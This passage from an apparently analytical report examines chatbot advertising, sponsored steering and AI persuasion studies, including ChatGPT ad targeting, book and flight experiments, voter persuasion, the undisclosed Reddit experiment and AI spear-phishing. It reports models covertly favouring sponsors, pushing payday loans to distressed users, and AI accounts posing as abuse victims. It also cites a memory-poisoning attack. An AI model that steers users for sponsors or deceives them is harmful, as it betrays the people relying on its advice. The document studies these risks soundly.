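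The news site 404 Media tested the system in October by buying two ads, which told ChatGPT users that OpenAI hires people to read chats. An advertiser can target a list only if it matches more than 25,000 accounts, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the findings, *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*. Shorter lists can only be used to exclude people from seeing an ad. OpenAI told 404 Media that it deletes the uploaded files after processing them, usually within a day.

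The 25,000-person minimum makes it harder to aim an ad at one person or a small group, if OpenAI checks how many people remain after any exclusions. But an advertiser can still choose a group that large for a shared weakness. A lender could upload a list of customers who had missed a payment, and OpenAI would not need to know what they had in common. Turning personalization off may not help. OpenAI promises not to use the other chats, ad history or topics of users who do this, but that wording leaves open whether they can still be on an advertiser's list.

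### Three ways to sell influence

Suppose the lender wants the borrower to take its £5,000 loan. It could pay for a labelled ad below the assistant's answer. The payment wouldn't affect the answer, so the assistant would still warn her that the repayments continue long after her contract ends in June. Personal data would help determine whether she saw the ad, but its wording would be the same for every user who saw it.

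The lender could instead pay for an ad that a model writes for her. Using the saved note about her anxiety, the model might write that she would sleep better with both cards paid off. The assistant's answer above the ad could be as candid as before. The gain from personalization would now depend on the ad's wording as well as its selection, and most experiments on tailored messages are relevant to this design.

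The lender could instead pay to change the answer itself, a practice called sponsored steering. The assistant might list the lender first or leave out the warning about June. The borrower would probably give the answer more weight than an ad, since she takes it for advice. If the assistant also hid the payment, the steering would count as manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, which defines manipulation as hidden influence.

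OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses the first design. But an advertiser can submit many versions of an ad and let the system choose the one that suits each user, which, with enough versions, comes close to writing an ad for each user. The ad that Buchodi captured had an empty field named "preamble". This may mean that OpenAI's software can add an introductory line to an ad, though the name alone doesn't show who would write the line or what information it would use.

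In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents. When a user clicks on an ad, a chat with the brand's own AI agent opens inside ChatGPT, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*. The furniture seller Wayfair was among the first to try them. The brand decides what information the agent draws on, as AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* explains, and the agent can adapt to what the customer tells it. Sponsored Agents therefore resemble the second design, but with a whole conversation instead of a line of text.

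Branded chats don't break OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers, since the user chooses to enter them. But the advertiser's messages now appear in the same app and form as ChatGPT's advice. The labelling has to be good enough for users to remember, several messages later, whether they are talking to the advertiser or to ChatGPT.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see conversations or memories, and that users can control personalization. Anyone can check that an ad is labeled and appears below the answer, and advertisers can confirm that their reports contain only totals. 404 Media's test showed how OpenAI's ad system treats uploaded lists. The privacy promise covers only advertisers. In September, 404 Media reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI.

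Outsiders have a harder time checking how the system picks an ad for a particular person. One account in Buchodi's data received six different ads in six conversations, and each ad matched the conversation's topic, from Beijing tours to basketball playoffs. Buchodi found no evidence either way on whether past chats also influenced the choice.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave ChatGPT* covers later research by Buchodi on 936 of the trackers that advertisers put on their websites. ChatGPT can leave a cookie in a user's browser for up to a year, and the trackers send OpenAI the cookie's identifier and the addresses of the pages visited, which included pages about a medical condition and debt services. Buchodi could not verify one major part of the system, so the research shows that OpenAI can receive this information but does not fully show how OpenAI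 uses it.

OpenAI's promise that advertising doesn't influence answers is the most important one and the hardest to test. OpenAI sensibly runs the orchestrator separately from the model that writes the answers, but a company could still train that model to favour advertisers. Hindustan Times noted in January that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims.

A researcher could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions thousands of times, on accounts with and without ads, and see whether it recommends a company more often once the company starts advertising. This should detect large favouritism on the accounts with ads, but it would miss favouritism that affected every account equally. An increase in recommendations could also have another cause, such as more press coverage around the time the company starts advertising. To rule out smaller effects, an auditor would need to see how OpenAI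 trains and instructs the model.

OpenAI has begun pilots with two firms that check ad placement, DoubleVerify and IAS, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Their job is to keep ads away from unsuitable conversations. This protects brands and perhaps some users, but it doesn't test whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers.

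Advertising could also affect answers without favouring any advertiser. A company earns more from ads if it knows what its users want to buy, so it has a reason to make its assistant ask about their plans and budgets. Peters, Cerf and Matz found that a chatbot's instructions greatly affected how much it learned about people's personalities. There is no evidence that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's questions for this purpose, and Awan says the company doesn't use ads to keep people on the platform for longer.

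### The incentive to change designs

At the end of August, OpenAI was earning less than $1 a year from ads for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. According to AdExchanger, it aims to reach $100 billion of ad revenue by 2030. Even if everyone on Earth used ChatGPT by then, that would be about $12 per person, so OpenAI would also have to show each user more ads, charge more for them or make them work better.

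OpenAI has already expanded what it offers advertisers. It stated in a June 2025 policy, quoted by Hindustan Times, that it did not process personal data for "targeted advertising", but just over a year later it was matching customer lists. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, called the ads below answers a "basic starting point", and some advertisers told Digiday that the ads had not yet justified their cost. An ad below the answer is easier to ignore than the answer itself, which is what users came for, and an advertiser that pays per click pays nothing when users ignore its ad.

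The main check on sponsored steering is the risk of losing users' trust. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Benji Shomair, who is in charge of making money from ChatGPT, told an industry audience that OpenAI ranks user trust first, user value second and advertisers third. This ranking is ethical and also makes commercial sense, since people who suspect that the advice is for sale can switch to another assistant. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. But these were OpenAI's own measures of its first ad design. The risk of losing trust also protects users only from changes they can notice, so a small bias in recommendations might cost the company nothing for years.

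Andrew Frank, an analyst at Gartner, told Digiday that user trust and advertiser value are "often incompatible" aims in a system that gives advice. The two aims conflict most when the best advice is to buy nothing. A hiker and a shoe seller may both gain when an assistant recommends suitable shoes, but a lender gains nothing if the assistant talks a borrower out of a loan.

### What other companies do

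Anthropic, which makes Claude, has rejected all three designs. In February 2026 it announced that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It made the same point in its Super Bowl ads. In one, a man asks his therapist how to communicate with his mother and hears about a dating site. The ad satirizes sponsored steering, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. AdExchanger reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Some people may have wanted an assistant without ads, but a Super Bowl campaign would probably have raised downloads whatever its message. The policy is a company promise that could change, and Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

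In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta excluded topics such as health, religion and politics, and did not at first apply the change in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Users may find it harder to connect such an ad with the conversation behind it than if the ad appeared directly below an assistant's answer.

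In May 2026, Google still limited its ads to its AI search features, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. Google tells advertisers more than OpenAI does about what prompted an ad. For some AI searches, its reports include a search term that is its best guess at what the user wanted. Microsoft places ads below the answers of its assistant, Copilot, and said in 2024 that Copilot would explain how an ad related to the conversation, which is a step towards the second design. Elon Musk came closest to proposing the third design when he told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. The plan's effect on users would depend on how clearly Grok marked the paid suggestions.

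### Access, intent and privacy

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't pay. More than 90% of ChatGPT's users are on the free version, according to The Decoder, and serving them is expensive. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. The Center criticizes the ads and argues that technology companies have long put advertising revenue before ethics. The projected loss supports OpenAI's argument, because somebody has to pay for free access, but it also supports the Center's concern, because it puts OpenAI under pressure to earn more from each user.

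OpenAI also argues that its ads need less information about people than older ads did. Samantha Jacobson, a vice-president at the company, said at an industry event in October that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what that person is trying to do. Evidence from older advertising makes this plausible. In the cosmetics campaign by Matz and colleagues, matching ads to personality sold little more than the best single set of ads would have sold if shown to everyone. Someone who has just asked which hiking shoes to buy is probably a much better prospect than someone whose personality suits the ad.

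But OpenAI also sells advertisers ways to reach particular people. A month earlier, Colleen Coulter, who leads its global ad solutions, had said that custom audiences add a new layer of relevance beyond the conversation. Advertisers would have had less reason to ask for targeting based on identity if identity mattered as little as Jacobson suggested.

Targeting by intent is also more personal in a chat than on a web page. An ad in ChatGPT relies on what the user wrote, whereas an ad for hiking shoes beside an article about Yosemite relies on what the author wrote, and the reader may have reached that page by accident. When the borrower asks about the loan, she may mention her debts, her job and the missed rent in a single message. An ad chosen from that conversation alone would count as unpersonalized, even though it drew on these revealing details. Turning personalization off would keep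 OpenAI from using her older chats, but the latest one might be enough to match her with a lender's ad.

She can avoid ads by paying for the Plus plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer, told Digiday that users might feel pressured to pay if they don't want their data used for ads. This pressure is hardest on people with money problems, who are the least able to pay and among the most attractive customers for expensive credit. Still, the borrower may be better off with a free assistant that shows ads than with no assistant, as long as the answer above the ad still includes the information about June.

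## What sponsored recommendations do to users' choices

OpenAI says that advertisers can't pay to change ChatGPT's answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what would happen if a company did sell its answers, by instructing chatbots to persuade people to choose sponsored products. Salvi and Horta Ribeiro had also worked on the GPT-4 debates, which measured people's opinions, but this study measured what people chose.

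In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. They were later paid the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this would happen during the experiment. The software made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and readers unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

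Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others used one of four versions of a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The first version gave every book its original description. The second had instructions to push the sponsored books hard without revealing that they were sponsored. The third pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. The fourth had instructions to persuade subtly, avoid suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length.

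| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
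| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing search with a chatbot did not significantly change how often readers chose sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share who chose them by 34 percentage points (interval 25 to 43). If persuasion didn't cause anyone to reject a sponsored book, it changed the choices of nearly half of the readers who would otherwise have picked something else. Results did not differ significantly between the five models used for the chatbots, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

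The models praised sponsored books almost every time and neglected the alternatives. They gave sponsored books about 67 more words of description, and often described the others flatly or added warnings about them. They rarely made outright false claims. Conversations with more of this neglect were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so some readers may have been easier to persuade. An assistant could do the same to the borrower by writing a warm paragraph about a sponsor's £5,000 loan and one dull line about a cheaper loan from a credit union.

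The experiment didn't include a search page with slanted descriptions, so it can't show how much of the effect required a conversation and how much came from biased text that would have worked as well on an ordinary web page.

### Labels and detection

People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The comparison is slightly less reliable because the researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks later, on newly recruited people. But even a drop of 13 points would have left nearly half of readers choosing sponsored books, far more than when the chatbot only listed them first.

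One likely reason is that the labels didn't change what the model wrote. Readers can tell from a label which book has a sponsor, but not that the model has deliberately made the other four sound dull. Sometimes the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Without labels, 22% of readers in the active persuasion group said they had noticed bias. About 11% said so in the two groups where nobody had tried to persuade them, so some of the 22% were probably suspicious by habit. Those who noticed active persuasion could usually identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of the books they named that were really sponsored, giving zero to people who noticed nothing. The score averaged 17.9% for active persuasion, 9.5% for subtle persuasion and 35.1% with labels.

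The last figure probably understates how many people knew about the promotion. The survey question was whether they had noticed "any bias", and someone who had read an open warning about promoted books might not have counted the promotion as bias.

When the persuasion was subtle, it gained the sponsor only 14 points over listing the sponsored book first, instead of 34. A company selling this kind of steering would have to weigh the lost sales against the risk of users noticing, and one worried about its reputation might well choose the subtle version. Users might not detect the steering from poorer answers either. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 paper on personalized advertising in chatbots, found that prompting models to serve ads lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

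### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had really convinced readers, because readers who had given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

This is a reasonable inference, but the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite recent books, so readers who were steered towards a sponsored book usually still got a decent one. In every group, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book, though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and weak preferences are easy to shift. The borrower would have more reason to compare her options and would stand to lose more if she didn't.

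The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Most people stood by their choice, but the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, by 3 points in the other chat group and by a non-significant 1 point in the search group. In the group with active persuasion and no labels, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book took the dollar instead, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. The drop was as large among people who had seen labels as among those who hadn't, which suggests that people learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

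A company that tracked only sales would see none of this. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, points out that standard tests comparing two messages measure whether the traveller booked. A message that steers people to a worse trip with a higher commission can look as successful as one that steers them to a better trip.

### What the chatbot knew about its readers

Before the task, participants answered questions about their age, gender, education and reading habits. The instructions that Salvi and colleagues published for the models include none of these answers, so the chatbot apparently had only what each participant typed, such as a request for novels about the Second World War.

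The researchers did not vary this information, so the study does not measure the contribution of personal data. It shows how strongly a chatbot can influence choices when people use it as a shopping assistant and it argues for a sponsor's products, but not whether a chatbot with a year of saved conversations would have done better than 61%.

When actively persuading, the chatbot tied sponsored books to tastes the reader had stated in the conversation 65 percentage points more often than other books. Conversations with more of this tailoring were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The tailoring may have swayed readers, but those who described their tastes in detail may also have been readier to take a suggestion, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

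Random sponsorship also leaves out an important use of data. A real advertiser would pay to reach people who were likely to want its product. Salvi and colleagues expect that such targeting could make persuasion even more effective. It could also make persuasion less harmful, since more of the people persuaded would get a book they liked.

The closest evidence on what a profile might add comes from the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which many more people changed their rankings of companies when the model had information about their circumstances. However, no sponsor was involved, and the gains were far smaller in the much larger political experiments. The ads that Meguellati and colleagues matched to personality were single lines of text outside any conversation. A simple, direct test would give the persuasive book chatbot the reader's purchase history in half of the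 conversations and withhold it in the rest.

### Which users a model steers

Other researchers have varied a fact about the user, but they measured what models recommended rather than what people chose. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost about half as much.

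A mild suggestion from the company was enough to change the advice of most models. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthier. The rate averaged 64.1% when details such as occupation suggested a privileged user, compared with 48.6% for a disadvantaged user. The difference was very small for Claude 4.5 Opus and large for Gemini 3 Pro. The exact size of Gemini's gap is unclear because the paper's introduction gives rates of 74% and 27%, a gap of 47 points, but its results section reports a gap of 57 points.

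In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to the wealthier-seeming user, although only three of the gaps were individually significant. The researchers also told GPT-3.5 Turbo how much money the user had and how much commission the site earned. At a 10% commission, it recommended the sponsored flight in 10% of trials when the user had $500, 70% when the user had $5,000 and 88% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

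In these tests, personal data affected which users the model steered, which is separate from how persuasively it argued. The pattern benefits poorer users, for whom an extra $700 is a serious loss. But the expensive flight had no clear advantage for rich users either, and a model can easily misjudge who is rich. Income was among the attributes that GPT-4 inferred least accurately from Reddit comments. A model might therefore recommend the expensive flight to a poor user who writes like a lawyer.

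Appearing poor does not protect users from sponsored recommendations when the sponsor wants poor customers. Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would recommend a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, when it was relevant to the user's request. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time. In a similar test by Maier and colleagues, a user described financial distress to an assistant that had been instructed to promote payday lenders. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

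Those counts may be somewhat too high, because the software counted any reply that named one of the lenders or contained a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply was a warning. The researchers read 30 replies and put the error below 2%. That sample is too small to support their estimate, since the error rate could be nearly 10% even if all 30 were classified correctly. Still, warnings are unlikely to explain most of the result.

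The flight results also depend on which model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models label the same replies from the open models, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%. The percentages in both papers are therefore best read as rough estimates.

### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could reduce the steering. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the company's instructions in place. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight, as measured by the strictest of the three classifiers.

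| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

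The paper's title credits the table, but the most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which was the answer the researchers were looking for. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open models. The table may have helped, particularly with the OpenAI models, but the researchers didn't test it alone.

When the company instructed GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. They fell to zero when the user asked for a table.

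The borrower could try this by asking for a table of every available loan with the total repayment for each. This would help less if the assistant had information on only the sponsor's loan, or if the company had instructed it to promote that loan as hard as Salvi's chatbots promoted books. In the flight test, both options were already in the model's context and the company's instruction was mild. The borrower would also have to suspect that she needed a table. Maier and colleagues think teaching people to ask for comparisons would be the most effective remedy for ordinary purchases, but they don't expect it to protect someone in financial distress, who can't shop around.

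### What people do after an assistant names a brand

Shopping experiments end when the participant makes a choice, but people who use an assistant at home can look a product up. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied this behavior in a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how AI assistants present brands.

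Assistants often mention brands that people already use, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Someone who asks about a Netflix download will probably visit Netflix that week anyway. In the full data, visits to a brand's website were already rising in the three days before the assistant mentioned it. Iannelli and Ai therefore focused on recommendations to people who, in the previous week, had not searched for the brand, visited its site or viewed its products at a retailer. They compared the seven days after each recommendation with three earlier weeks for the same person.

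| Action within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| Viewed its products at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point |

The increases after a neutral mention were much smaller, at 1.8, 1.1 and 0.3 points. Searches rose by only 0.6 points for competing brands that the assistant could have named but didn't, compared with 4.4 points for the brands it recommended in the same replies. This makes it unlikely that the increase came from people just browsing more that week or shopping for that kind of product in general.

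The study doesn't fully establish that the recommendation caused the searches, because assistants tend to name brands that fit the request. Someone who asks for a running watch with a long battery life might have found the same brands without the assistant. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that they can't rule out an interest in the particular brand that arose during the conversation, and that only a randomized experiment could. They also withheld the size of the panel for commercial reasons and did not observe purchases.

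The researchers did not study sponsored recommendations or vary what the assistants knew about people, so their findings are useful mainly for showing what a sponsor might be buying. People rarely clicked links in the assistant's answer and mostly reached the brand through search, so the seller's records would show those visits as coming from the search engine. The order in which an assistant named brands made little difference to later searches, much as putting a sponsored book first had little effect in the chat experiment. If paid mentions work the same way, a lender could gain customers from a single favourable sentence about its loans, and neither the borrower's browser history nor the lender's sales reports would show where her interest began.

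## Campaigns, fraudsters and others who bring their own data

A lender that advertises in ChatGPT relies on OpenAI's data and reaches people who are already using an assistant they know. Campaigns and fraudsters that contact people directly have to buy, scrape or steal personal data, and some of it will be out of date or describe someone else with the same name. They also have to get people to read their messages, and those people have little reason to trust a sender that hasn't given them months of useful advice.

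Outsiders can still have detailed data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Working alone with an AI model, the hacker combined stolen and leaked data into a search tool with tens of millions of rows, which let visitors search by name for people linked to a political movement. The hacker wanted to expose these people, but someone else could use the same records to persuade or defraud them.

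### What models make cheaper

Before language models, an outsider who wanted to write to one particular person had to pay someone to research the target, write the message and answer any reply. Microtargeting avoided most of this cost by sorting people into groups and showing everyone in a group the same ad. A language model can do the research, writing and replying for each person at very little cost.

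AI probably saves the most time in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people and models argued for policies in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take one person more than 2,300 hours.

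But lower costs help every side in a political contest. Jones and Bergen cite a prediction that cheap text will draw more groups into influence campaigns, but they also say that messages for opposing sides may cancel each other out.

### Experiments on voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with an AI model changed voters' preferences during three national elections. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants placed themselves between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows the difference between the two groups' final positions, adjusted for their starting positions.

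| Election | Participants | Usual instructions | Without facts | Without tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | Not tested |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 8.4 points |

These gaps are between groups that models pushed in opposite directions, so if both models were equally effective, each would account for about half the gap. The researchers say the effects are larger than those usually found for video advertising.

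Only the Polish experiment varied tailoring. With the usual instructions, the model was told which candidate the participant preferred and how strongly, how likely they were to vote, which issue they cared about most and why, and how they viewed a candidate's position on it. The untailored version was given none of this. It was also told not to adapt to the participant's concerns, questions or reactions during the conversation, so it was more restricted than an ordinary chatbot without a profile.

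Even so, removing all tailoring narrowed the gap by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from narrowing the gap by 6.0 points to widening it by 2.9, so tailoring may have mattered a good deal or not at all. Removing facts narrowed the gap by 7.7 points, which fits the earlier finding that models persuade best when they focus on information.

The average may hide differences between voters. Without tailoring, the estimated gap fell from about 12 points to 6 among people who leaned well towards Karol Nawrocki, the conservative candidate, but rose from about 8 to 11 among those who leaned equally far towards his rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. This pattern was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046) and has no obvious explanation, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

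The study also gives only weak evidence that a profile helps to bring out voters. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the tailored model that favoured him raised people's stated chance of voting by 4.4 points compared with the model that favoured Nawrocki. The effect disappeared without tailoring, but it also disappeared in a version that kept the personal information and dropped most of the advice on how to persuade. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the tailored model had no significant effect on turnout.

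All of these outcomes are survey answers, not votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political environments.

### What campaigns and covert operations have done

American campaigns already use models to hold text conversations with voters. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies. The software also records what each voter wants from politicians, which campaigns use to shape later messages. A campaign that starts with little more than a phone number can therefore collect its own personal data.

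Few people reply, though. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells such a service, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of recipients answer and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. A rival firm, Convos, worked for a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, about one for every hundred voters contacted.

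These figures, which come mostly from the vendors, measure use and not the effect on votes. A rough calculation shows why that effect could be small. If each conversation moves a voter by 5 points, about half the gap in the Polish experiment, and 1% of people who get a text have a conversation, the average movement among all recipients is 0.05 points. If tailoring accounts for 0.8 of the 5 points, it contributes 0.008 points to that average.

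Doubling the number of people who reply would double the total effect. Personal data may therefore help a campaign more by identifying who will reply, and what they will reply to, than by improving the argument that follows. Experiments with paid participants can't measure this because the participants are already being paid for their attention. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message online varies far more than how persuasive it is.

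The effect also fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Voters may also be tired of political texts. Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that the texts worked until campaigns overused them.

Anthropic describes nine covert operations that used its Claude models, including an election platform built by a Turkish technology company. The platform's operators used census data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia and find divisions over race, religion and royalty. They also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. The targeting was detailed, but it was aimed at constituencies rather than individuals, and Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread among real communities.

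Another operation, aligned with an Iranian opposition movement in exile, cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The impostor relied on trust the activist had already earned instead of building it over months. An outsider may also exploit people's trust in an assistant by planting false memories that affect its later answers, as Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden in Memory*.

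Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the largest real audiences belonged to state broadcasters that already had listeners. Anthropic sees operations being prepared but can't directly observe what happens afterwards, so it could miss a successful private conversation. It also reports only the cases it caught and chose to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the groups behind such operations typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. As with Cambridge Analytica, there is much better evidence that people have used these methods than that the methods worked.

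### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where users award deltas to persuasive comments.

In the generic condition, the model received only the post it was answering. In the personalized condition, it also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the writer's posting history. A third condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

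The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that personalized comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic comments about 17%, and comments from the specially trained model about 9%. Human comments earned them about 3% of the time. If the researchers divided the comments evenly, the margin of error around the 1-point gain from personalization was at least 4 points. The inferred attributes may have been wrong or irrelevant, and the generic model already had the writer's explanation of their opinion.

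The comparison with human commenters attracted more attention but is harder to interpret. The researchers did not randomly assign people to write the human replies, and ordinary users may write only a joke or a single sentence. The accounts also invented personal histories. One claimed to be a survivor of rape, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may have come from these false claims of experience, which an honest commenter could not make.

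The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and switched to personalized arguments without going back to the university's ethics committee. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, that they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. This is a serious argument, since studies with informed volunteers can't show how people respond to a hidden persuader. But it doesn't explain why the accounts had to impersonate victims of abuse, and the people put at risk had no chance to refuse. After the complaints, the researchers decided not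 to publish formally, so their figures are preliminary and were never peer reviewed.

### Why fraud may reward personal data more

In phishing, a fraudster sends a message to trick someone into opening a harmful link or revealing information such as a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested personalized phishing emails against generic ones on 101 volunteers.

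| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic | 12% |
| Personalized, by human experts | 54% |
| Personalized, by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalized, by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error around each of the higher figures is roughly 20 points. The study was too small to show that the model was as good as the experts, but the gap between personalized and generic emails is too large to attribute to chance. The AI system gathered accurate and useful information about people in 88% of cases and wrong information in 4%.

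The 42-point gap probably overstates the effect of the personal data. The generic emails were ordinary phishing messages, not the best a model could write without knowing the recipient, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of personalization from that of better writing. An earlier study with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, shows how much the writing can matter. Between 19% and 28% of people clicked on generic emails, 30% to 44% clicked on GPT-4's, and 69% to 79% clicked on emails that people had written using established rules for making a message convincing. Clicking is only the first step in a fraud, and neither study measured whether anyone would have lost money.

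Still, there are good reasons to expect personal data to help fraudsters more than political campaigns. The same fact about a policy may persuade most voters, so tailoring the message to each voter would add little. A fraudster's pretext, the false reason for making contact, works only if it fits the recipient's life. A homeowner would know that a message about overdue rent wasn't meant for her, but a tenant might believe it, particularly if it gave the right month and amount. Correct details make the message relevant and also make the sender look entitled to know them.

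A fraudster also needs far fewer successes. Suppose that accurate details raise the success rate from 1 in 1,000 people to 5 in 1,000. A campaign would gain 4 votes for every 1,000 people it reached, which would matter only in a close election. A fraudster who took £2,000 from each victim would make an extra £8,000 from the same number of people. The victim has to believe the message only until she pays, whereas a voter has to stay persuaded until election day, despite hearing from the other side. A wrong detail may lose the fraudster only one potential victim, so even unreliable stolen records could be worth using.

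## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

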